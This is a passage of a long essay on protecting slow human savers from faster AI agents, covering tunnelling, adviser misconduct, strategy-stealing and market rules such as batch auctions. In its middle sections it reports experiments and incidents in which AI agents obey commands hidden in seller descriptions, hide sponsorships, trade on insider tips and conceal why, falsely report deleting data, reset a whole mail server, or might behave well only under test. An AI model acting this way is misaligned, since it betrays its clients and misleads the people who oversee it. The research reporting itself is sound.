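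These models therefore can't show a client losing her savings to a trick she had never imagined. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that the literature "should not be understood as saying" that such outcomes can't happen. In one of the rare models that allow for surprises, an employer loses money because she doesn't know that a worker can improve short-term results in ways that reduce future profits. Carlier and Davidson learned little from this result because it follows directly from the assumption that the employer doesn't know this.

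Hanson replied that people can make this complaint about any theory, and that real clients already fail to foresee many things their agents do. Still, Carlier and Davidson's search weakens his argument. If economists have rarely modelled agents much cleverer than their clients, their failure to find large rents is only weak evidence that such agents would take small rents, though the shortage of models isn't evidence that the rents would be large.

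Carlier and Davidson expected rents to rise if cleverer agents were harder to monitor, and to fall if many copies competed for the same work. But competition can't safely remove the premium that keeps an agent honest. If a digital mind offers to manage an account for almost no fee and with little supervision, the client should ask how it expects to profit. Agents could compete more safely by offering larger bonds or accepting closer inspection.

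Carlier and Davidson found no work on the rents that AI agents might earn, but some related research has since appeared. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) examines an AI agent that charges for the computing effort it uses, and so has an incentive to use more than the job needs. In both this paper and *Adaptive Contracts*, the agent's advantage comes from making choices the client can't see, not from being cleverer than she is.

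Economists' usual remedies may also work differently on AIs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that an AI agent has no interests of its own, so incentive pay is useless. The difficulty is that the client can't write down everything she wants. For example, an agent told to resolve customers' complaints quickly may close them without resolving anything. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues instead that it makes sense to analyse AI agents as if they had interests, because developers train them to maximise some objective. Ems would certainly have interests, since they would have human personalities.

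### Richer clients and richer managers

When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario needed unusually large rents, he said it didn't. He said ordinary rents would make AI systems richer, and humans would lose influence relative to them. He expected humans to become richer in absolute terms unless there was a conflict, much as China's growth makes Americans richer but gives them a rival. Hanson had understood him to mean that humans would become poorer, so part of Hanson's dispute with Christiano came from confusing absolute wealth with share of wealth.

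Rents would shrink the human share just as the new companies in the previous section would. If managers in Hanson's economy kept and reinvested a tenth of the gains for a year, humans would end the year about 2,200 times richer but with 54 per cent of their original share.

As with digital founders, this happens only if the managers own themselves. If a company owns them, a saver whose index fund includes that company gets a little of her money back.

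### Cheap shares and forced sales

Company managers are agents of the shareholders, and one large shareholder can often control them. The result may be tunnelling, which is the transfer of a company's value to its insiders at the expense of its other shareholders. According to Kellogg Insight's *“Equity Tunneling” Affects Market Outcomes* (2012), insiders can divert the company's profits, trade assets with it at unfair prices, or use share issues and forced buyouts to take the other shareholders' stakes. The last method can work as follows:

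1. A company worth $100 million has one million shares. Its controlling shareholder owns 60 per cent, and small shareholders own the other 40 per cent, worth $40 million.
2. The company issues four million new shares at $10 each, a tenth of what existing shares are worth. The controlling shareholder buys them all for $40 million.
3. The company is now worth $140 million, or $28 a share. The small shareholders' stake has fallen to $11.2 million.
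4. The controlling shareholder forces them to sell at a quarter of that value, $7 a share. They receive $2.8 million.

This happened often in Bulgaria after the government privatised more than 1,000 companies in 1998. In *How Does Law Affect Finance?*, Atanasov, Black and colleagues (2010) traced 822 of them until 2003 and found that 560, or 68 per cent, either increased their number of shares by at least a fifth in a single year or left the stock exchange. Atanasov, Ciccotello and Gyoshev (2005) estimated that forced buyouts between 1999 and 2001 paid small shareholders about a quarter of what their shares were worth.

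Many small shareholders received no offer. In 386 cases, nobody had traded the company's shares for three months, so the company could leave the exchange without buying anyone out. The small shareholders kept their shares, but the company no longer had to send them accounts.

Shareholders had a right to buy new shares in proportion to what they owned, and using it would have prevented the loss in the second step. But companies gave them little notice, and they couldn't sell the right. Buying also made little sense if the controlling shareholder might soon force them to sell for even less. In December 2000, Sofarma shares traded at around 13 lev when the company announced an issue of new shares at 1 lev. The issue increased the number of shares more than sixfold. If the market price was fair, a shareholder who bought none of the new shares lost about 78 per cent of her money.

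Bulgaria changed the law in 2002. Companies now had to give every shareholder the right to buy new shares, and shareholders who didn't want to use that right could sell it. Forced buyouts needed the approval of the regulator and of most small shareholders, and companies could no longer leave the exchange without making an offer.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| New shares that small shareholders bought, compared with their proportional part | Almost none | About all |
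| Average buyout price, as a multiple of the company's yearly sales | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| Median buyout price, by the same measure | 0.07 | 0.30 |

The buyout figures are less certain because they come from only 31 offers. However, 79 companies that had already left the exchange, and so weren't subject to the new rules, kept diluting their small shareholders as before. This makes it more likely that the law caused the change.

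Companies at high risk of tunnelling also became more valuable. Black told Kellogg Insight that their share prices "roughly tripled". The study's main measure of value, which counts debts as well as shares, rose 40 or 80 per cent relative to low-risk companies in early 2002, depending on how the researchers defined high risk.

Meanwhile, the reported profits of the high-risk companies fell. Atanasov and colleagues think that insiders who could no longer take the small shareholders' stakes diverted more of the profits instead, though they can't rule out other causes. The small shareholders still gained overall.

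These insiders weren't relying on being cleverer than small shareholders, who could see that an offer was a thirteenth of the market price but had no good defence against it. Changing the law was therefore enough to help them. But the shift towards diverting profits suggests that insiders look for whatever methods remain, and digital managers would probably search more thoroughly. Atanasov, Black and Ciccotello conclude in *Law and Tunneling* that there is little tunnelling in the United States, but complex transactions and excessive pay in shares can still escape control.

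### How human advisers behave

The best evidence on dishonest advisers comes from *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016), which used the public records of 1.2 million people who worked as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, such as a customer's complaint that ended in a settlement. The median settlement was $40,000 and the mean was $550,000. Settlements cost the industry almost half a billion dollars a year, less than 0.002 per cent of the $30 trillion that advisers helped to manage. The true cost is higher, because the records include only detected misconduct.

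Financial advisers who are caught in misconduct often stay in the industry. About half lose their jobs within a year, but 44 per cent of those find another job in the industry within the same period. Advisers with a record of misconduct are five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

Firms don't have a strong financial reason to fire offenders. Egan and colleagues estimate that firing one saves the firm about $55,000 in expected settlements over the next year, but offenders who keep their jobs bring in about $52,000 a year more than those who are fired. This rough calculation leaves out client losses that never lead to a settlement.

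There is little evidence that more able financial advisers are much more likely to commit misconduct. In a given year, about 0.6 per cent of advisers commit misconduct that ends up on their record. An adviser who manages 10 per cent more money is only 0.005 percentage points more likely to do so, perhaps because they have more clients who could complain. Advisers with an extra professional qualification are about 5 per cent less likely to offend, though those who have passed the exams for investment advisers are more likely to. These advisers are all human, so the figures are weak evidence of how a manager far cleverer than its auditor would behave.

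Misconduct by advisers is more common at firms that serve ordinary savers and in counties with more older people and fewer graduates. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in customers who don't know that records of misconduct exist or how to read them. A simple program could check an adviser's record before a saver hands over any money.

### Paying for trust

Honest managers can also be expensive. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) cites figures showing that actively managed American mutual funds have trailed the market by about 0.67 percentage points a year after fees. Some studies put the gap at 2 points when they include what savers pay brokers and advisers.

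Gennaioli and colleagues compare money managers to family doctors to explain why savers pay them so much. In their model, people are too anxious to buy shares on their own, and a manager they trust makes the risk feel smaller. This trust comes from personal contact, familiarity and advertising, not from past results. Clients end up better off than if they had left everything in the bank, but the trusted manager can charge them more than its costs.

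Suppose shares return 5 percentage points more than a bank account, and a saver worries roughly one and a half times as much about risk with her second-choice manager as with her favourite. In the model, she stays with her favourite at a fee of up to 1 per cent of her savings a year, even if the other manager buys the same shares and charges nothing. Competition therefore doesn't push the fee down to the cost of managing the money.

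The highest fee the investor will accept is always a fifth of the extra return, so it would be 2 per cent if shares returned 10 points more than the bank. In an economy that doubled every month, a fifth of the gains would be a very large rent. If managers kept and reinvested it for a year, humans would be about 1,200 times richer, but their share of the economy would fall to 28 per cent of its starting level.

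A trusted manager also has a reason to tell clients what they want to hear. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, managers who thought technology shares were overpriced could still earn more by selling such shares to clients who wanted them. If a digital mind could win trust as easily as the persuasion experiments suggest, it could profit in the same way without lying about what it had bought.

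Cleverer managers may also charge more because they earn higher returns. In 2004 Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued that investors compete for the most skilled managers, whose higher fees absorb most of the benefit. Gennaioli and colleagues doubt that this explains today's fees, because investors lose on average after paying them and the most expensive funds often perform worst. If copying made skilled digital managers plentiful, they couldn't charge as much for skill, but those that investors trusted could still charge for that trust.

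Savers also have to find a good manager. Gârleanu and Pedersen (2016), in *Efficiently Inefficient Markets for Assets and Asset Management*, model this search and conclude that small investors should hold passive funds. Suppose it costs $5,000 to identify a manager who will earn an extra 1 per cent a year after fees. The search is worthwhile for someone with $10 million, who gains $100,000 a year, but a saver with $50,000 gains only $500. If an honest digital assistant could do the search for $5, it would be worthwhile for the small saver too.

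## How well do AI agents serve the people they act for today?

A digital assistant that could, for $5, find a small saver an honest manager would help her only if the assistant were honest too. It might also read her contracts, compare fees and check her records. If everyone had a loyal and able agent, the intelligence of digital minds might do humans little harm, because humans would have digital minds working for them too.

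### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano, who fears that AI advisers will mislead their clients, also wrote the best-known statement of this hope. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he supposes that AIs with goals of their own control 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. He then assumes that a group of humans with the same resources as those AIs could "steal", or imitate, any strategy they use to gain influence over the future, and gain about as much. Humans could divide into 99 such groups, each with AI as good as the rival AIs. No group would have an advantage, so humans should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence.

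Christiano thinks strategies for making money are among the easiest to copy, because a loyal AI can do what a disloyal one does and put the proceeds in its owner's account. It doesn't have to copy each trade, since an equally able agent would buy some underpriced shares before its rivals even if they beat it to others.

One reader replied to Beren's argument about landowners that human owners with loyal and competitive AI would have no unfaithful managers and would know as much as their rivals. The reader compared them to an aristocracy that owned 90 per cent of the capital and also had 90 per cent of the industrialists working to enrich it.

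Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Some involve violence or threats, but at least four concern money:

- Loyal AI may be harder to build than AI with goals of its own. He considers this the most important.
- A rival who changes what the owner wants also changes what her loyal agent does.
- AIs with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to combine their resources than humans do.
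- Humans want to spend money as well as accumulate it. If the AIs invested everything and humans invested only a tenth, the AIs' 1 per cent could grow to roughly 10 per cent.

He concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true, but is close enough to the truth to be a useful starting point.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, objected that an agent that goes along with its owner's mistakes will do much worse for her than one that understands her real goals and pursues them with superhuman skill. The gap would be widest if disloyal AIs exploited her mistakes. For example, if she insisted on keeping her money in old bonds while the economy doubled every month, an obedient agent would let her fall behind. Christiano replied that he had broader instructions in mind, such as "Make me money", provided that the owner stays in control of the profits. Such instructions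 would avoid many of her mistakes, but they give the agent more freedom, so she has to trust it more.

Ordinary savers' hope of keeping their savings in these markets depends on AI agents that match their rivals' skill, stay loyal and cost little. Researchers have begun to test today's agents for skill and loyalty.

### Weak agents against strong ones

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long market in second-hand goods for 69 of its employees (*Project Deal*, Anthropic, 2026). Its model Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then did all the bargaining without consulting anyone.

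Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

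People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't measurably help. Sellers who gave this instruction got more for their goods, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. On this evidence, a saver couldn't make up for a weak agent by telling it to bargain hard.

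The participants were volunteers trading cheap goods with colleagues. Anthropic also charges more for its stronger models, so it benefits from this result. But an earlier academic study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It had nine models haggle in simulated sales of real cars, electronic devices and homes. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its own budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost.

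| Weaker agent | Loss when it sells | Loss when it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5, second-hand goods | About 13% of the average price | About 12% of the average price |
| One of three weak models against DeepSeek-R1, simulated sales | 7–14% | 1–2% |

The second row is based on 39 negotiations, and the most expensive items affect its figures most. All of these models are now well out of date.

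In the simulation, a weak agent cost sellers much more than it cost buyers, so retirees are more exposed because they mostly sell. But a retiree who sells 4 per cent of her savings a year and loses 14 per cent on each sale would lose only about 0.6 per cent of her savings a year. She also doesn't need to haggle over listed shares, because they have a market price. A weak agent would do more harm if she sold a house or a stake in a private company.

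Zhu and colleagues found that buyers' agents bargained less hard when they had larger budgets. Many also revealed their budget when the seller asked, despite instructions to avoid this, and some then paid more than the retail price. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed to pay more than its budget in nearly 12 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for several stronger models. A saver might therefore get better deals if she doesn't tell her agent how much she has, and she would be safer if her bank enforced the spending limit.

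*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining between buyers and suppliers and found that giving the buyer a more capable model didn't necessarily increase its profit. More capable models tended to reach more balanced deals, possibly because developers train them to be fair and agreeable. Those traits may suit the public, but clients want a negotiator who favors their interests.

### Taking the first offer

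Some agents lose money through bad habits, even when the other side has no special skill. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built for Microsoft, in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent had to find the cheapest business that met all the customer's requirements.

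When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

All the models favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60 to 100 per cent of the time. This gave the first business to reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later ones. In such a market, a fast seller would beat a cheaper or better one, even with no human slowing the buyer down. Requiring the agent to collect several offers before choosing might remove much of this advantage.

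Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat by inventing awards and reviews or hiding commands to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Hidden commands often led GPT-4o and two small models to send all their payments to the cheating business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick.

Later models still have some of these weaknesses. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models on websites with nudges, which are design features, such as a preselected option, that steer people without forbidding anything. The models were highly susceptible. Reasoning for longer changed which nudges worked on them but didn't make them immune, and mainly the largest models learned to resist preselected options this way.

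A saver could lose money in the same way if their agent chose a fund on a website that the fund's seller designed. An agent that chose from a plain list of funds and fees would give the seller fewer chances to steer it.

### Agents with a sponsor

A capable AI agent may still serve someone other than its user. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models help customers book flights. The company running the service earned a commission from some airlines, and its instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour them. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as an otherwise similar one.

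In another test, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes suggested a sponsored flight instead, and the researchers recorded whether it mentioned the sponsorship. In a third test, a customer in financial trouble asked for advice, and the model had instructions to promote a payday lender (which makes very expensive short-term loans) when this would benefit the customer.

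| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship | Recommended the payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | More than 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | More than 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | More than 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

A model could pass one test of loyalty and fail another. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the payday lender, but when it suggested a sponsored flight, it almost never mentioned the sponsorship.

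Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights' prices, times or stops. The models misled customers by leaving things out or by praising the sponsored flight. They also recommended the expensive flight more often to customers who seemed rich (64 per cent of the time) than to those who seemed poor (49 per cent).

Instructions to act only for the customer helped with most models but not all. With these instructions, GPT-5.1 and a smaller version of it usually recommended the sponsored flight more often, sometimes more than 90 per cent of the time.

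Customers may be able to protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated tests of this kind on 12 models and found that a short request from the user removed the preference for sponsored products in every model, except when the products were harmful, such as the loans. Someone desperate for money may not think to ask for a comparison, and a comparison of payday lenders wouldn't show her that she should avoid all of them.

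People also have to suspect a problem before they ask for a table. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. Twenty-two per cent of people chose a sponsored book when they used an ordinary search engine that listed those books near the top, compared with 61 per cent when they used a chatbot instructed to promote them.

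When participants saw a "Sponsored" label and a warning, 56 per cent still chose a sponsored book, a drop that could be due to chance. When the chatbot had instructions to hide what it was doing, 41 per cent chose a sponsored book, and only 15 per cent said they had noticed any bias. However, participants had little reason to resist, because the books were cheap and the sponsored ones were no worse on average than the others.

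An AI trader may deceive the person it works for even without a sponsor. In a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio for a company under financial pressure. It often traded on an illegal insider tip, and when it did, it usually hid the reason from its manager. GPT-4 is very old by today's standards, but the experiment shows that an agent can deceive its client while trying to make the client money.

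### Advice that nobody has paid for

When no sponsor is involved, AI can give sensible financial advice. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing. They sent versions of these requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed its answers for life. Nearly all the simulated savers built up more than $10,000 by age 30 and put money in broad share funds. They held few individual shares and little cryptocurrency.

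This is roughly what economists recommend, and better than what most people in the survey were doing. But the advice relied on simple rules and round numbers. People who followed it spent too little in retirement, and cut their spending sharply after losing a job even when they had enough savings not to.

The advice also depended on how people asked. Requests written by men, people who knew more about finance and people who had used AI for financial advice before led to about 5 per cent more wealth at 60. This gives some support to Wei Dai's objection, because an agent that closely follows its owner's wishes will also reflect her fears and gaps in knowledge. The model also treated men differently, recommending more shares when the researchers added "I am a man" to an otherwise identical request. Choukhmane and colleagues estimate that such differences in treatment explain about a third of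 the gap between men and women in recommended share funds.

Other tests are less encouraging. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models based their investment advice mainly on how much risk clients said they were willing to take, and largely ignored how much they could afford to lose. A retired man who says he enjoys risk would therefore get a portfolio full of shares, even if he needed all his money next year to pay for care. Models given access to web search took more of clients' circumstances into account, but not all of them.

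Agents may also have investment preferences of their own. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) gave models balanced arguments for and against various investments to reveal which they favoured. Models with strong preferences tended to stick to them even when the evidence was against them. An agent that favours technology shares might keep buying them for a client who had asked for energy companies. If millions of savers used copies of the same agent, anyone who knew which shares it favoured could buy them first.

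### Who gets the better agents?

Around half of adults in the United States and Britain say they use AI for financial guidance, according to surveys that Choukhmane and colleagues cite. That may be more than the share who consult a human adviser. These figures don't show whether ordinary savers' agents are as good as the agents they deal with. Anthropic assigned its models at random, but in a real market the rich could buy better ones. Zhu and colleagues warn that ordinary consumers may rely on small models on their phones when they bargain with large companies that run much more capable ones.

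Poorer savers could get agents that are less loyal as well as weaker, because people who can't pay for an agent may end up with one funded by advertising. OpenAI has begun to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and Wu and colleagues expect products with advertisements to serve their users substantially worse than those without.

One advantage of software over human advisers is that a copy of the best agent is exactly as good as the original. A nurse and a billionaire can't both hire the best lawyer in New York, but they could use copies of the same AI. The billionaire could still pay for more computation.

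Suppose better thinking saves 2 per cent of every dollar traded. A woman who sells $2,000 of shares a year would gain $40, so she would lose money if she paid more than that for the thinking. A fund that trades $400 million a year would gain $8 million, so it could pay for its agent to study each trade for far longer. If the woman put her savings in the fund, she would benefit from that extra thought at almost no cost, as long as the fund's manager was loyal.

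### Can an AI owe anyone a duty?

*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, examines whether today's AI could meet four duties that American law imposes on people who act for others.

| Duty | What a human agent must do | Why today's AI falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act only for the client | The companies that train and run it can build in their own interests, and outsiders can hide commands in what it reads |
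| Disclosure | Tell the client what she would want to know | Its account of its own reasoning is unreliable, and it is bad at predicting what a task will cost |
| Care | Be as competent as a reasonable professional | No agreed standard exists for AI agents, and the same agent may succeed at a task one day and fail the next |
| Obedience | Follow lawful instructions and refuse unlawful ones | It misses instructions in long tasks, and can't reliably tell who is giving them |

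Some of the reported failures are severe. One agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. Another told a researcher it had deleted certain names, when it had removed them from one file but could still see them in its current session.

Cheong and colleagues argue that suing an AI agent for a loss it causes would be pointless, because it has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. Suing a company is also difficult, because one company may have trained the model, another may run it and a third may have built the app, and the client can't see which of them made the harmful choice. Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit as part of their work, but the tests courts use to decide what counts as part of the work, such as whether the employee acted for personal reasons, don't fit software.

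They suggest dividing the duties among all the companies involved, as American law already does for investment advisers, brokers and custodians. They would also lower the burden of proof for clients when a company holds the evidence.

American law imposes duties on investment advisory firms, so a client who hires one has a company to sue even if the firm uses AI to choose her investments. A person who asks a general chatbot what to do with her pension has much less protection.

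The case against AI's competence rests partly on Zhu and colleagues' tests of old models, and future agents will probably make fewer mistakes. But a more capable model would still take instructions from several companies with their own interests. Ems might fit the law better than today's AI does, because an em could own property and fear losing its job.

### Agents that nobody can grade

Researchers could grade the agents in these experiments because the researchers knew the right answers, such as which flight was cheaper or which restaurant met the customer's needs. If a far more capable agent recommended an investment strategy that no human understood, they would have to wait years for the results or ask another AI to judge it. An agent clever enough to recognise a test might also behave well during it and differently with real money. A good score would therefore be weaker evidence of loyalty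 in a far more capable agent than in today's agents.

Stronger models already break budgets less often than the weakest ones and fall for fewer tricks, so these failures may fade as AI improves. Loyalty hasn't improved as consistently. Wu and colleagues compared larger and smaller models from seven companies. The larger models treated customers better in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly better in the GPT family, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. This suggests loyalty depends more on how a company trains its models than on how capable they are, although seven families is a small sample.

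The price gaps may also be a poor guide because they come from contests between models released within a few years of each other. An agent that thought 1,000 times as fast as its opponent might win far more than 14 per cent. The gap could be close to zero between two copies of the same agent with equal time to think, however clever they were.

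## Can laws and market rules protect slow investors?

The law may still protect a saver whose AI agent is weak or disloyal. How well it protects her depends partly on how much she has to understand or do. Disclosure rules help only if she or her agent understands what a seller reveals. Duties on sellers and bans on products require less of her, though she may still have to notice a breach and complain. Changing how an exchange matches orders can protect her even if she has never heard of the change.

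### Disclosure

Suppose a bank has to print on the first page of a contract that it earns 6 per cent on the sale. A saver who knows that plain funds charge 0.1 per cent will turn it down, but one who doesn't know what other investments cost will learn very little from the figure.

Disclosure can even backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they inflated their advice more, and the people guessing didn't discount it enough to compensate.

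A program that reads every document could make disclosure useful to people who never read any. Williams (2026), in *How SEC's e-delivery rule could cut paperwork, costs for advisors*, reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has proposed making electronic delivery the default for the disclosures that firms owe investors. This may make the documents easier for a program to read. But a paper letter is also a separate source of information that could reveal when a screen is showing something false, and savers who accepted the default would lose it.

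### Duties, refunds and bans

American investment advisers have to act in their clients' interest. Britain's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires financial firms to offer ordinary customers fair value and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. These duties protect customers even if they don't understand the product, but somebody has to show that the firm broke its duty, which is hard when only the firm knows what it did.

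Refunds avoid part of this problem. Since October 2024, British banks have had to repay most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money to another British account, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments. The victim doesn't have to prove that either bank did anything wrong. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad or losses on investments that weren't fraudulent.

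Regulators can also ban a product. In 2018 the EU's securities regulator banned firms from selling ordinary investors binary options, which are bets that pay a fixed sum or nothing. It restricted contracts for difference, which are bets on price changes, usually made with borrowed money. National regulators had found that 74 to 89 per cent of ordinary customers' accounts lost money on these contracts.

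A digital mind could get round a ban on a product by designing a slightly different one the same day. A list of permitted products would be harder to get round, because anything new would stay off sale until somebody had examined it. The drawback is that savers would miss good new investments during the review.

A cap on total fees also works no matter what the seller calls each charge, as long as it covers every charge. Britain caps charges on the default funds in workplace pensions at 0.75 per cent a year, but the cap excludes trading costs. A manager who earned money from the fund's trades could therefore take more without exceeding the cap.

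### Auctions instead of races

Exchanges could replace races with batch auctions, the frequent auctions mentioned earlier. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, by Cramton, Budish and Shim, suggests one every tenth of a second, for example. Suppose the woman with the standing order to sell her drug company shares at $50 has 100 of them, and news makes them worth $80 each while she sleeps.

1. For a tenth of a second, the exchange collects orders without matching them.
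2. Three fast traders see the news, and each tries to buy 100 shares. They bid $79.50, $79.80 and $79.90.
3. The exchange looks for a price at which buyers want exactly as many shares as sellers offer. Any price between $79.80 and $79.90 works, because only the highest bidder would pay it.
4. The exchange chooses $79.85. Everyone who trades in that auction pays or receives the same price, so she gets $79.85 a share although she would have accepted $50.
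5. The other bids go into the next auction, unless the traders withdraw them.

In a continuous market, the first of the three to arrive would have bought her shares for $50. In the auction, arriving a millionth of a second earlier doesn't help a trader, so traders have to compete by offering a better price.

Speed would still matter a little if an exchange held an auction every tenth of a second. In 2010 a company spent $300 million on a cable that cut a signal's round trip between New York and Chicago from 16 thousandths of a second to 13 (Budish, 2023, *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*). With auctions, that lead would help only when news broke in the last 3 thousandths of a second before an auction, or about 3 per cent of the time. Even then, two traders with the same lead would bid against each other.

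The woman gets a good price only because several buyers have the same news. If only one trader knew about the drug trial, it could buy her shares for $50.

The best interval between auctions is uncertain. Taiwan's stock exchange cut its interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014. In *Call auction frequency and market quality*, Twu and Wang (2018) found that the market worked better overall. The finance professor Ravi Jagannathan found that auctions a minute apart make price crashes significantly less severe. Neither interval would let a human catch up with a digital mind. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would have 83 subjective minutes to think between auctions held every five seconds.

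### Speed bumps

Some exchanges keep continuous trading but make certain orders wait, a method known as a speed bump. If only traders who accept existing offers have to wait, market makers get a head start on cancelling offers that news has made out of date. If everyone waits equally, the fastest trader still arrives first. The American exchange IEX avoids this problem by updating some of its customers' orders itself, without the delay.

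The delays below come from *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019). Le Moign's *Securing Passive Liquidity* (2024) studied the German exchange Eurex and reviewed earlier work on the other two exchanges.

| Exchange | Who waits | How long | Change in spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX, United States | Everyone | 350 millionths of a second | Fell by about 3% |
| TSX Alpha, Canada | Traders who accept existing offers | 1–3 thousandths of a second, at random | Rose by 0.006 percentage points |
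| Eurex, Germany | Traders who accept existing offers | 1 or 3 thousandths of a second | Posted spreads fell by 15.9% |

The Eurex result is weaker than it looks. In Le Moign's study of options on French shares, the spread that traders actually paid fell by only 0.6 per cent. For options that also traded on the rival exchange Euronext, which had no speed bump, posted spreads fell by 8.5 per cent on Eurex and 7.2 per cent on Euronext. Options that traded only on Eurex attracted fewer high-speed traders, but nothing else about them changed significantly. Le Moign suggests that traders who left Eurex made Euronext more competitive. Something unrelated to the speed bump could also have improved trading in the options that both exchanges offered.

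Traders still compete on speed when an exchange adds a speed bump, a short delay on orders, because the first trader through it still wins. Mariana Khapko and Marius Zoican estimated that delaying only the traders who accept offers would cut spending on speed by about 20 per cent, and that delaying everyone wouldn't change it.

For the sleeping woman, an auction is much better than a speed bump. A speed bump's delay of three thousandths of a second gives a market maker's computer time to cancel an offer, but it is far too short for a human to react. The speed bump helps her only indirectly, by letting market makers offer narrower spreads.

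### Taiwan switches to continuous trading

The best evidence on batch auctions comes from Taiwan's stock exchange, which replaced its five-second auctions with continuous trading on 23 March 2020. Until then, it was the only large stock exchange that relied mainly on batch auctions. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) and *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (Citadel Securities, 2022) reached opposite conclusions about the change.

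| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison market | South Korea | Hong Kong |
| Market makers' losses to better-informed or faster traders | Up 36.4% | Not measured |
| Cost of trading | Up 5.1% | Down by NT$550 million to NT$1.36 billion a year |
| Shares on offer | Down 3.4% at the best price | More than doubled across the best five prices |
| Trading volume | Up | Up by 15 percentage points more than in Hong Kong |

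Citadel Securities is a large market maker, so it has a stake in the answer. Its method is also weaker, because it inferred spreads from how much prices moved in two minutes instead of measuring them directly, and those movements have other causes. Taiwan's prices became only about 5 per cent steadier under continuous trading. Citadel Securities reports that continuous trading made them 18 per cent steadier because it assumes they would otherwise have become less steady, as Hong Kong's did when the pandemic began.

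Indriawan and colleagues matched 100 of Taiwan's largest companies with similar Korean ones and left out the worst months of the pandemic. They also found that under continuous trading, the part of the spread that covers market makers' other costs and profits fell by 10.9 per cent, perhaps because market makers could sell unwanted shares sooner. In less-traded shares, this fall offset the extra losses to fast traders, so the cost of trading didn't change.

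Whoever is right, the effect on a slow saver is tiny. Buying and then selling a large company's shares cost about 0.22 per cent before the switch, so a 5.1 per cent rise in that cost adds roughly 0.01 percentage points. A saver with $100,000 who replaced a tenth of her shares each year would pay about $1 more a year. The saving that Citadel Securities calculates is even smaller, at most 0.002 per cent of the value traded.

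Exchanges have a financial reason to avoid batch auctions. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (2022), a later University of Technology Sydney summary of Indriawan and colleagues' study, reports that the switch to continuous trading drove away some ordinary trading but attracted more trading by arbitrageurs, which raised the exchange's revenue.

Some exchanges now run auctions alongside continuous trading. *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* (Zhang and Ibikunle, 2021) links European auctions lasting less than a second to smaller losses from trading against better-informed traders.

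### Cooling-off periods

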